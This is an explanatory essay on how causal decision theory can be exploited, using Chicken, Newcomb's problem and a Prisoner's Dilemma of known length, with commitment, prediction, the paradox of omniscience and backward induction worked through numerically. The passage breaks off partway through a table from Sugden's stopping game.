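# How causal decision theory can be exploited in Chicken and in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length

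## What is causal decision theory, and what counts as exploiting it?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice under which an agent should pick the available act with the best expected effects, while holding fixed its beliefs about everything the act cannot cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory. The two theories agree on most everyday choices. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, and the clearest example is an act that somebody has already predicted.

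A predictor with its own interests can exploit a CDT agent if it knows how the agent will respond to each thing the predictor might do. It can then choose its own behaviour so that the agent's best remaining act is one the predictor likes. Two standard games, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, show how this works.

### How the theory values an act

CDT comes in several versions, which agree in ordinary cases. The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the simplest in 1981:

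EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

Here A is an act, and each Kᵢ is a state of the world that the act cannot influence, or more exactly a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend, if at all, on what it does now. P(Kᵢ) is the probability the agent gives to that hypothesis. U(A and Kᵢ) is the utility of doing A if the hypothesis is true, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The agent works out the sum for each act, using the same weights P(Kᵢ) every time, and takes the act with the largest sum.

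An agent can make the wrong choice by picking the wrong states. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had more fun if she did not study. Her mistake is to treat "pass" and "fail" as states, when studying affects which of them comes about. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. She values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2. Lewis's method uses three states instead: she would pass either way (0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail either way (0.1). Studying then has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

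So CDT credits an act with everything it causes. But when two people choose simultaneously and without communicating, neither can influence the other's choice, so each treats the other's possible moves as the states. *Decision Theories*, a primer written for the online forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption of independence makes CDT exploitable, because people work hard to predict one another and then act on their predictions. The assumption covers only choices the agent cannot affect. If the other player will see today's move before making tomorrow's, CDT counts the influence on tomorrow's move like any other effect.

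### The two games

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other driver.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Go straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

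The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, each spends one year in prison if both keep quiet and three years if both inform. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. The following table numbers these outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with keeping quiet labelled "cooperating" and informing labelled "defecting".

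| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One act *dominates* another if it gives the agent more in every state. Defecting dominates cooperating because it gives the agent 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A CDT agent therefore prefers to defect whatever it expects its partner to do. If it assigns probability q to its partner cooperating, the expected value of cooperating is 2q and that of defecting is 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for any q.

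Chicken has no dominant act, so what a driver should do depends on what she expects the other driver to do. A player's *best response* is the act that gives her the most, given what the other player does or what she believes the other will do. Let p be the probability the driver gives to the other driver's going straight. Swerving is then worth −p, and going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. The two are equal at p = 1/10, so she should swerve if p is higher and go straight if it is lower. If she thinks the odds are even, swerving is worth −0.5 and going straight is worth −4.5, so she swerves.

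CDT by itself therefore does not select a move in Chicken. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also says that either choice is defensible, given suitable beliefs about the opponent. An opponent who can raise p above one tenth can determine which move CDT selects.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which both players defect. Chicken has two in which nobody randomises, and in each of these one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, which leaves the other indifferent between the two acts and gives each of them −0.1 on average. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could do better by going straight. The definition doesn't determine which of Chicken's equilibria the drivers will reach, and each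 driver prefers the one in which they go straight and the other swerves.

### A prediction already made

In both games, the other player may have based their choice on a prediction of what the agent would do. Newcomb's problem is the easiest place to see how CDT handles such predictions. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

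Let m be the agent's probability that the million is there. CDT values one-boxing at m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more. It uses the same m for both because the agent's choice can't change what the predictor has already done. So two-boxing dominates. In the textbook's argument for two-boxing, a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise the agent to take both boxes.

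Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given that the agent performs the act. For an agent who believes the predictor is right 95% of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an expected value of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

A CDT agent can two-box without doubting the predictor. It can be quite sure that the predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. In that case m is close to zero, and two-boxing is still better by $1,000.

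Lewis, and separately Allan Gibbard and William Harper, observed that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each face a Newcomb problem when they are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. One twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it. CDT therefore recommends defection, and *Decision Theories* points out that it does so even when an agent plays against a copy of itself and could prove that their choices will match. With the payoffs above, the copies get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 2 each.

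### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

CDT, as stated so far, ranks acts, which are the things an agent can do in its current situation. One can also rank *policies*. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face, including situations that the policy itself prevents.

Suppose that in Chicken one driver sees the other's move before making her own. She has two acts but four policies: always swerve, always go straight, copy the other driver, or do the opposite. If she picks the best act each time, she does the opposite, because the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, and the best response to one who swerves is to go straight. A first driver who foresees this goes straight, and the second driver gets −1. If the first driver instead foresees that she will go straight no matter what, the first driver can swerve for −1 or crash for −10, and so swerves,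 which gives the second driver +1. Her policy requires her to crash if the first driver goes straight, which she would never choose as an act, and she gets +1 only because the first driver swerves. If the first driver has misjudged her, or has already lost control of the steering, they crash.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe an *ex ante* ("from beforehand") standard, which judges policies by what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it faced the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have wanted to commit to one-boxing, even without a near-perfect predictor. If the predictor is right three times in four, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

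Those figures rest on an evidential reading of "best policy", as Cooper and colleagues note. A causal theorist can also rank policies in advance, but the ranking depends on when it is made. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no later resolution can affect the prediction, so CDT favours two-boxing from any later standpoint. Functional decision theory, the subject of *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and updateless decision theory avoid this dependence on timing because their decision rules define what the agent is choosing more broadly.

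### Three senses of "exploited"

People call CDT exploitable based on quite different results, and an argument that works for one result can fail for the others.

An agent may be *held to its worst equilibrium*. In Chicken, this is the outcome in which it swerves and the other driver does not. Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, use the term "follower" for an agent that assumes its behaviour has no effect on its opponent and best-responds to that opponent. They pair it with a leader strategy named Bully, which works out how the follower would best respond to each move Bully could make, then always plays the move that gives Bully the best result. In Chicken, Bully always goes straight. Their version of the game has different payoffs but the same structure. When only one driver goes straight, that driver gets 3.5 and the one who swerves gets 1.5.

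*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a similar result for learning programs. Two naive learners playing Chicken settle into one of the lopsided equilibria without either steering the other. When the programs take each other's learning into account, one can steer the other into the equilibrium it prefers by moving towards going straight whatever the other does. Philosophers discussing CDT don't have in mind programs that learn over many rounds, but a follower in Littman and Stone's sense, like a CDT agent, takes the opponent's behaviour as given. Exploitation requires an opponent who arranged the loss, so a naive learner that gets −1 by bad luck has not been exploited.

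Alternatively, an agent may *miss a gain that both players could have had*. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 2. Littman and Stone ran pairs of followers, built with a simple trial-and-error learning method, through 30,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Over the last 5,000 rounds, the followers averaged about 1.2 per round. "Exploited" is a slightly odd word for this, because the partner loses as well. The swerving driver in Chicken misses no such joint gain, because she gets −1 and the other driver gets +1, and any change that helps her hurts the other driver. Two defectors are also not stuck in the worst of several equilibria, since the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one.

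In the last and most damaging sense, an agent is exploited when it *accepts a loss that it was free to refuse*. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, define this as losing money despite having the option to walk away losing nothing. None of the cases so far qualifies. The swerving driver could not guarantee herself 0, because her only other act risked −10. The defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is guaranteed at least 1. The two-boxer gains $1,000 and would refuse to pay more than that to play, since a CDT agent can work out that the opaque box will be empty.

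Oesterheld and Conitzer have two reasons for wanting a case of this last kind. The first is that ending up with less than another agent proves little about whether an agent is irrational. For any decision theory, somebody could design a problem that pays people for using a different one, and philosophers still dispute whether the two-boxer's poor result in Newcomb's problem shows irrationality. The second is practical. Newcomb's predictor hands out money and gets nothing back, so hardly anyone will ever meet one, and an agent could be wrong about the problem and lose almost nothing. But if a CDT agent would knowingly enter a deal that loses it money, whoever is on the other side has a motive to seek out such agents.

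## Why does a causal decision theorist lose at Chicken to an opponent who models it?

A CDT driver swerves if she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the other driver will go straight. An opponent who knows this only has to push her estimate above one in ten to make her swerve.

The threshold is one in ten because a crash is worth −10 to each driver. A worse crash would lower the threshold and make a CDT driver swerve more readily. Let p be the probability that he goes straight, and suppose a crash were worth −C to each driver. Swerving would be worth −p to her and going straight would be worth (1 − p) − Cp, so the threshold would be 1/C. If a crash were worth −1,000, she would swerve at any probability above one in a thousand.

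### The leader's calculation

Suppose the opponent can fix his move first and let the causal decision theorist respond. He works out her best response to each of his moves and compares the results.

| His move | Her best response | He gets | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Go straight | −1 | +1 |
| Go straight | Swerve | +1 | −1 |

The opponent goes straight, using the leader strategy that Littman and Stone named Bully. Given what he is doing, the causal decision theorist is right to swerve, since her only alternative is a crash. She loses because he could predict that she would choose the best response to whatever he did.

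He counts her swerving as an effect of his going straight, but it is one only if his going straight changes what she believes before she chooses. If both drivers choose at the same moment and she has learned nothing about him, p doesn't change and his plan to go straight is just a gamble. So he needs a way to commit to going straight and a way to show her that he has.

### Commitment and the discarded steering wheel

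A *commitment* is a step that makes a later act certain, even if that act is no longer the best one when the time comes. The idea explains how a player can gain by giving up options, and Fontaine (2024) places the economist Thomas Schelling among its most influential analysts. In the standard example from Chicken, a driver tears off the steering wheel. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, add that he does it "in full view" of the other driver. He can then no longer swerve, and because she sees this, her estimate p rises to nearly 1.

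According to Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, Schelling remarked that the game "virtually disappears if there is no uncertainty". A driver wins by leaving the other driver with the last clear chance to swerve. The other driver then moves second instead of simultaneously, and her best response is clearly to swerve.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) treats conflict and common interest as parts of a single structure, and the steering wheel trick depends on both. The drivers disagree about who should swerve, but neither wants to crash. Tearing off the wheel wouldn't work against a driver who didn't mind crashing.

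Most threats are less convincing than a missing steering wheel. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a threat sincerely and then change their minds. A persuasive threat of war may deter an aggressor, he says, but the difficulty is to keep it from sounding like a bluff. In Chicken, though, a threat can work without being very persuasive. If the opponent announces that he will go straight, the CDT driver swerves unless she is at least 90% sure that he is bluffing and will swerve at the last moment. This is one reason people have compared nuclear crises to Chicken. The strategist Herman Kahn, quoted in The New York Review of Books, defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Even a modest risk of disaster can be enough to make the other side back down.

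A commitment that nobody notices is much more dangerous. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union switches on a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. It plans to announce the machine a few days later, but the attack comes before the announcement.

Suppose one driver commits to going straight, and the other swerves if they notice the commitment but goes straight if they miss it. If r is the chance that they notice, the committed driver gets +1 with probability r and −10 otherwise, which averages 11r − 10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each averages −0.1, so committing does better only if r is above 0.9. The committed driver averages +0.45 when r is 95% and −0.65 when r is 85%.

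That assumes a driver who misses the commitment always goes straight. If she goes straight only with probability s, the committed driver meets an oncoming car with probability s(1 − r), and committing has an expected payoff above −0.1 whenever that product is below one tenth. A CDT driver who has seen nothing and thinks the other driver is equally likely to swerve or go straight will swerve anyway, so a commitment she doesn't notice does no harm. The danger is an opponent who hasn't noticed the commitment and is already confident that the other driver will swerve, for example because she thinks she has made the winning commitment herself.

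The leader also needs to be right about which game the other side is playing. Many analysts have treated the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as Chicken, in which the United States chose between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chose whether to withdraw its missiles. Brams and Kilgour dispute this, because in Chicken the best outcome for the United States would have been to attack while the Soviet Union was withdrawing. President Kennedy instead offered to lift the blockade and not to invade if the Soviet Union removed the missiles, and his brother Robert feared that an immediate attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". On their reading, the United States preferred a compromise to attacking during a withdrawal, but preferred an air strike to leaving the missiles in place. A Soviet leader who expected the Americans to back down, as a driver in Chicken would, could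 have been badly wrong.

### An opponent who only predicts

If the opponent makes no commitment, predicting the CDT driver accurately isn't enough to beat her in Chicken. He picks his best response to his prediction, so he goes straight if he expects her to swerve, and swerves if he expects her to go straight. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) argues, by contrast, that an opponent who accurately models a CDT agent will soon outwit it, because the agent holds its beliefs about the opponent's prediction fixed while it considers different acts.

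When her opponent is a perfect predictor, a CDT driver's expectation about her own act confirms itself. If she expects to swerve, she concludes that he foresaw this and is going straight, so swerving is her best act. If she expects to go straight, she concludes that he foresaw that and is swerving, so going straight is her best act. CDT permits both outcomes, and she loses only in the first.

CDT doesn't require the driver to start out undecided, but if she does, she tends to end up in the losing equilibrium. Her confidence that he will go straight equals her confidence that she will swerve, and going straight is better for her only if that is below one tenth. So she must be more than 90% confident of going straight before CDT recommends it. If she starts out unsure, swerving looks better. As she notices that she is inclined to swerve, she becomes more confident that he has foreseen it and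 will go straight, which makes swerving look better still.

With an imperfect predictor, there is a range of accuracies in which CDT won't support a good policy. Let a be the chance that the prediction is right. A driver whose policy is to go straight gets +1 when her opponent predicts her correctly and −10 when he doesn't, which averages 11a − 10. A driver whose policy is to swerve gets −1 when he predicts her correctly and 0 when he doesn't, which averages −a. Going straight is the better policy when a is above 5/6.

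| Accuracy of the prediction | Policy of going straight | Policy of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.20 | −0.80 |
| 85% | −0.65 | −0.85 |
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 99% | +0.89 | −0.99 |

Brams and Kilgour give a general formula for such thresholds in games where each player has two moves and the predictor has no dominant move, and it also gives 5/6 here. In their calculation, the probability of each prediction depends on the act under consideration. They acknowledge that in Newcomb's problem this method may conflict with choosing the dominant act. CDT uses the same probabilities for both acts, which makes a difference when the predictor's accuracy is between 5/6 and 9/10.

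If the opponent predicts with 85% accuracy, for example, going straight is the better policy by 0.2. But a CDT driver who expects to go straight thinks there is a 15% chance that he has misread her and will go straight too. With p at 0.15, going straight is worth −0.65 and swerving is worth −0.15, so she changes her mind and swerves. She reasons that swerving at the last moment can't change a prediction he has already made, and that removing a 15% risk of a crash matters more than giving up a likely gain of 1. But an opponent who predicts this well will usually have foreseen that she would swerve and gone straight, so her average payoff is −0.85.

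The threshold also depends on how bad the crash is. If a crash has a payoff of −C, going straight is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy is above C/(C + 2). For a payoff of −1,000, the predictor has to be right about 99.8% of the time. A worse crash therefore makes it easier for a committed leader to win, but riskier to rely on being predicted.

The case changes again if the opponent predicts her by running a simulation, because she may not be able to tell whether she is the real driver or the simulated one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs three simulations of a participant, she should think there is only a 1/4 chance that she is the real one. Cooper and colleagues analyse a similar predictor, who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or to fill the opaque box at random. A simulated driver's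 choice causes the prediction, so the possibility that she is simulated gives her a reason, under CDT, to choose the act she wants the opponent to predict.

The same reasoning can be applied to Chicken. Suppose there is one simulation, the driver has even odds of being the simulated driver, and she cares about the real driver's payoff in either case. If her other copy goes straight, then going straight instead of swerving gains 11 if she is the simulation, because it turns a crash into a win, and 1 if she is real, for an average gain of 6. If her other copy swerves, then going straight gains 1 if she is the simulation and loses 9 if she is real, for an average loss of 4. She still does whatever she confidently expects her other copy to do, so she can still lose by swerving. But she now goes straight if she is more than 40% confident that her other copy will, whereas without the simulation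 she needed to be more than 90% confident.

### Why the better predictor can lose

The other driver can also exploit a predictor who always best-responds. If she knows that he will foresee her move, she can go straight and rely on him to swerve.

The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the *paradox of omniscience*. In *Superior Beings* (2007), he uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would fare against an ordinary person, and Chicken is his first illustration of the paradox. The ordinary person decides to go straight. The omniscient being foresees this and has to choose between swerving and crashing, so it swerves, and the person gets the best outcome. Brams points out in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that the person must know the being is omniscient, because otherwise they would have no particular reason to expect it to swerve.

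Predicting an opponent is a handicap only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can foresee the other's move always wins. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams finds that six of these, including Chicken, are vulnerable to this form of the paradox, in which the ordinary player gets their best outcome and the omniscient player does worse. All six have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Brams and Kilgour show that in eight other games, a good enough predictor helps both players reach a cooperative outcome that isn't an equilibrium, and that the predictor ranks this outcome at least as highly as the other player does. Prediction hurts in Chicken because the players want different equilibria, and the player who responds to the other's move has to accept the equilibrium the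 other player picked.

Brams proposes to resolve the paradox by changing the rules so that players can make further moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023) replies in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience is not the only divine property that is a disadvantage in them. Brams's new rules do little to help the two drivers, because a driver without a steering wheel can't make a countermove, and neither driver can make one after a crash.

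*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar difficulty for computer programs. In its example, a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't know how the program works in detail but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any larger number would get it nothing, so the human gets $9 and the program gets $1.

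The program in the example follows updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that looked best before any observations. A CDT program with the same powers would also write 1, and any agent that works out the opponent's move and then gives the best reply can lose this way. The human can't count on getting 10, though, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write the 0 that the human needs.

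The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to something close to Chicken. Each player asks for $1 or $2, and they get nothing if both ask for $2. A player who knows that the opponent is a predictor with accuracy *a* does better by asking for $2 if *a* is more than half, because asking for $2 yields $2*a* on average and asking for $1 guarantees $1. The required accuracy is much lower than in Chicken because two greedy players merely get nothing.

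One commenter on the post observes that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another replies that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose, not stupidity. The rock wins because nothing the opponent does or might do will make it swerve. A human who has decided to go straight against a known predictor is in much the same position. She has made no binding promise, but the predictor sees that she won't swerve, so he responds as he would if her car had no steering wheel.

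The name *agent simulates predictor* comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has limited computing power and forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about it in general terms. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor, so it can find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. Taking both boxes then seems best, but the predictor can foresee this and leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and received the million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits this case, in which more computing power appears to hurt, to Gary Drescher. The extra power makes no difference to a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, since it takes both boxes either way, but the case is awkward for theories that would otherwise recommend taking one box.

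An agent can always use less computing power than it has, so having more should never be a reason for regret. It could ignore what its simulation shows, but this only helps if the opponent knows that it will. If the human in the number game writes 9, wrongly believing that the program will respond to it, and the program writes 5 anyway, both get nothing.

### How much can a CDT agent lose?

One formal version of CDT, a computer program that can read its opponent's code, limits the damage. It works out the payoffs for every pair of moves, then tries to prove which move the opponent will make. If it finds a proof, it plays the best response. Otherwise, it plays its part in a default Nash equilibrium. Even if the opponent has read the program's code, the program treats the opponent's move as something its own choice cannot change.

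Its designer guarantees that either the program gets at least as much as it would in its worst Nash equilibrium, or its opponent gets no more than it would in that same equilibrium. In Chicken, the program's worst equilibrium gives it −1 and its opponent +1. Since +1 is the most anyone can get, an opponent who cares about its own payoff can't gain by pushing the program below −1. The program may still crash into an opponent it fails to predict, but then the opponent also gets −10.

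Chicken fits the guarantee because the leader's winning move, going straight, is also his best response to a driver who swerves, so the two end up in an equilibrium. The guarantee fails in games where a leader can do better by committing to a move that isn't a best response. The first number in each cell of this example is the follower's payoff.

| A game where leading pushes the follower lower | Leader plays left | Leader plays right |
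|---|---|---|
| Follower plays up | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Follower plays down | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Left is the leader's dominant move, and the only Nash equilibrium is (up, left), which gives each player 2. But if the leader visibly commits to playing right, the follower's best response is down. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 1, which is less than its equilibrium payoff. So a leader that can commit to acting against its short-term interest can sometimes take more from a CDT agent than the Chicken example would lead us to expect.

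The program's designer also considered a more stubborn version, which plays a best response only if doing so would give it more than its default equilibrium does. Suppose its default in Chicken is the equilibrium in which it goes straight and the opponent swerves. If it proves that the opponent will go straight, swerving is its best response but would give it only −1, so it goes straight anyway. An opponent that reads the code and wants to avoid a crash will therefore swerve. But against a car with a rock on the accelerator, the stubborn program crashes and gets −10, when the ordinary one would have swerved and got −1.

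### When the CDT driver moves first

CDT allows an agent to be the leader. If a CDT driver can tear off her steering wheel before the other driver has chosen, and he will see it and respond, then her act causes him to swerve, and she counts that effect in full when deciding. Doing this is worth +1 to her. If she expects to get −1 otherwise, she would give up as much as 2 units of payoff for the chance. Topper likewise says that CDT agents in general would gladly bind themselves if they could do so visibly, even though they have to give something up to do it.

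When two CDT drivers meet, the one who can commit first therefore wins, unless both commit before seeing what the other has done, in which case they crash. Once the second driver sees that the first has torn off his steering wheel, tearing off her own would only cause a crash, so she leaves it on and swerves.

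## Why does causal decision theory defect in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length?

In Chicken, the opponent gains at the CDT driver's expense, but when two CDT agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, both do badly. Both know from the start exactly how many rounds they will play. The standard argument concludes that they will defect in every round, which gives each of them half of what they would have got by always cooperating.

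Defecting in every round is harder to justify than defecting in a single-round game, because a player's move can influence what her partner does in later rounds, and CDT takes that influence into account. The argument for constant defection therefore has to show that cooperating in one round wouldn't cause him to cooperate in the next.

### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose there are ten rounds with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. *Backward induction* solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that players choose a best response at each step.

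In round 10, there is no later round to influence. Defecting gives each player 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect, no matter what happened in the first nine rounds. In round 9, each player can work out that nothing she does will change her partner's choice in round 10. Only the payoff from round 9 matters, and defecting is again better by 1. In round 8, both players know that they will defect in rounds 9 and 10, so they defect in round 8 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. According to *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa presented this argument in 1957, and it leads to constant defection however many rounds there are.

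Each player ends with 10, but would have ended with 20 if both had cooperated in every round. They are exploited only in the weak sense that they miss a gain both could have had.

The same reasoning can also hurt one player and help others. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 markets. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating one, but fighting the first might seem worthwhile if it would scare off the other 19. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the store tolerates the competitor. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the 19th market would scare nobody either, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors therefore enter. Reinhard Selten published this "chainstore paradox" in 1978.

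### What the argument assumes

The payoffs have to include everything the players care about. If a player would give up more than 1 point to avoid betraying a cooperative partner, she might cooperate in round 10, and the induction, which starts from defection in that round, would fail.

The players also need to know when the game ends, or at least a round beyond which it can't continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can be sure they will never do business more than a million million times. They would cheat each other in that last possible transaction if they ever reached it, so the induction can start there. The induction fails if there is always some fixed chance of another round, because then no round is certain to be the last. With the payoffs above, two players can sustain cooperation if that chance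 is at least one half and each threatens to defect forever after the other's first defection. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even in a game of finite length, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

The most demanding assumption is *common knowledge* of rationality: both players are rational, both know that they are, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. In round 9, a player has to know that her partner will choose rationally in round 10. In round 8, she has to know that he will defect in round 9, so she has to know that he knows that she will choose rationally in round 10. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so ten rounds require nine layers. If the players are rational but their knowledge is only two layers deep, the argument establishes defection only in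 the last three rounds.

The players must also keep this knowledge whatever happens during the game. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each would still have to be certain that the other was about to defect for the first time.

### A result about equilibrium

Constant defection can also be derived without assuming common knowledge of rationality. In every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game, both players defect in every round they actually play.

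Take any pair of strategies and find the last round in which either player cooperates. Suppose it is round 6, and one of the players who cooperates in it considers defecting instead. She would gain 1 immediately. Her partner was already going to defect in every later round, so he cannot punish her any further, and she still gets at least 1 in each of those rounds by defecting. She would do better by switching, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Rasmusen gives a similar proof, and adds that the result still holds if both players simultaneously commit to a strategy for the whole game before it starts.

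*Notes for repeated games* cites a more general theorem. If every equilibrium of the single-round game gives each player only the lowest payoff that the other can force on them, then in any equilibrium of the repeated game, the players play a single-round equilibrium in every round. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because a player can always get 1 by defecting, and gets no more than 1 in the only equilibrium. Chicken doesn't meet it, because a driver can force the other down to −1 by going straight, but some equilibria give the other driver more than that. This lets the drivers reward and punish each other. The chain store game also has an equilibrium in which the store threatens to fight every competitor and none of them enters. The threat doesn't lower the store's payoff, because the store never has to carry it out.

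The equilibrium result concerns only what the players actually do. If the first player always defects, the second loses nothing by planning to cooperate in round 6 if the first cooperates in round 5, because that never happens. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' strategies are best responses to each other from every point the game could reach. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect at every such point.

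Equilibrium also requires more than rationality, because each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's actual strategy. A CDT agent responds to what she believes the other's strategy is, and she may be wrong. Suppose she believes that her partner will cooperate until she defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Defecting throughout would give her 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would give her 21, so CDT recommends that. Always defecting is therefore not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, as Rasmusen also points out.

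If both players hold this belief about each other, they both cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last and get 19. This isn't an equilibrium, since either player could have got 20 by defecting one round earlier. But each player chose the best act given her beliefs, and both got far more than 10. To show that CDT agents will always defect, one has to show that they couldn't have such beliefs.

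### Why many people doubt the conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, imagined humanity playing 100 rounds against the Paperclipper, an artificial intelligence that cares only about paperclips. He asked whether it is really rational for both sides to "steadily defect against each other for the next 100 rounds". In each round, a million fewer people survive if both sides defect than if both cooperate, so constant defection means 100 million fewer survivors. Neither side has any affection for the other, so hidden kindness can't explain why cooperating is appealing.

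A reply in *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the assumption about beliefs, arguing that humanity shouldn't take for granted that the Paperclipper is a perfect reasoner who assumes that humanity is one too, and so on. Real people don't seem to reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

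As *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* holds, someone can consistently accept defection in a single round and still doubt it in a game of a hundred rounds. The case for defecting in a single round requires no assumption about what the other player thinks.

Several critics in the late 1980s went further and argued that the assumption about beliefs undermines itself. *Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz 2000) lists Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden among them. Their objection concerns what happens if a player makes a move that the argument rules out.

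Suppose a player cooperates in round 1. Backward induction assumes that her partner knew she would defect, so he now has to revise his beliefs. He might conclude that she is irrational, that she thinks he is, or that she hopes to start a pattern of cooperation. Backward induction also assumes that he will still expect her to defect in every remaining round, but her cooperation gives him a reason to doubt that she will.

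If she can foresee his doubts, cooperating may be her best move. Suppose she cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 to see whether he will join in. He defects in round 1, as expected. If her move then persuades him, they both cooperate from round 2 to round 9 and defect in round 10, which gives her 17. If it doesn't, she gets nothing in the first two rounds, defects from then on and ends with 8. She would have got 10 if both had defected in every round, so the attempt is worthwhile if she thinks its chance of working is more than 2/9 (about 22%). Under CDT, she should then cooperate, even though the original argument was that she would defect if she was rational.

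Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, develops the objection in a shorter game. Players A and B take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Whoever continues pays £1, and the bank then gives the other player £10. A moves first, and the game ends after A's second turn at the latest.

| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops on his first turn | 0 | 0 |
| B stops on her turn | −1 | 10 |
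| A stops on his second turn | 9 | 9 |
| A continues on his second turn | 8 | 19 |

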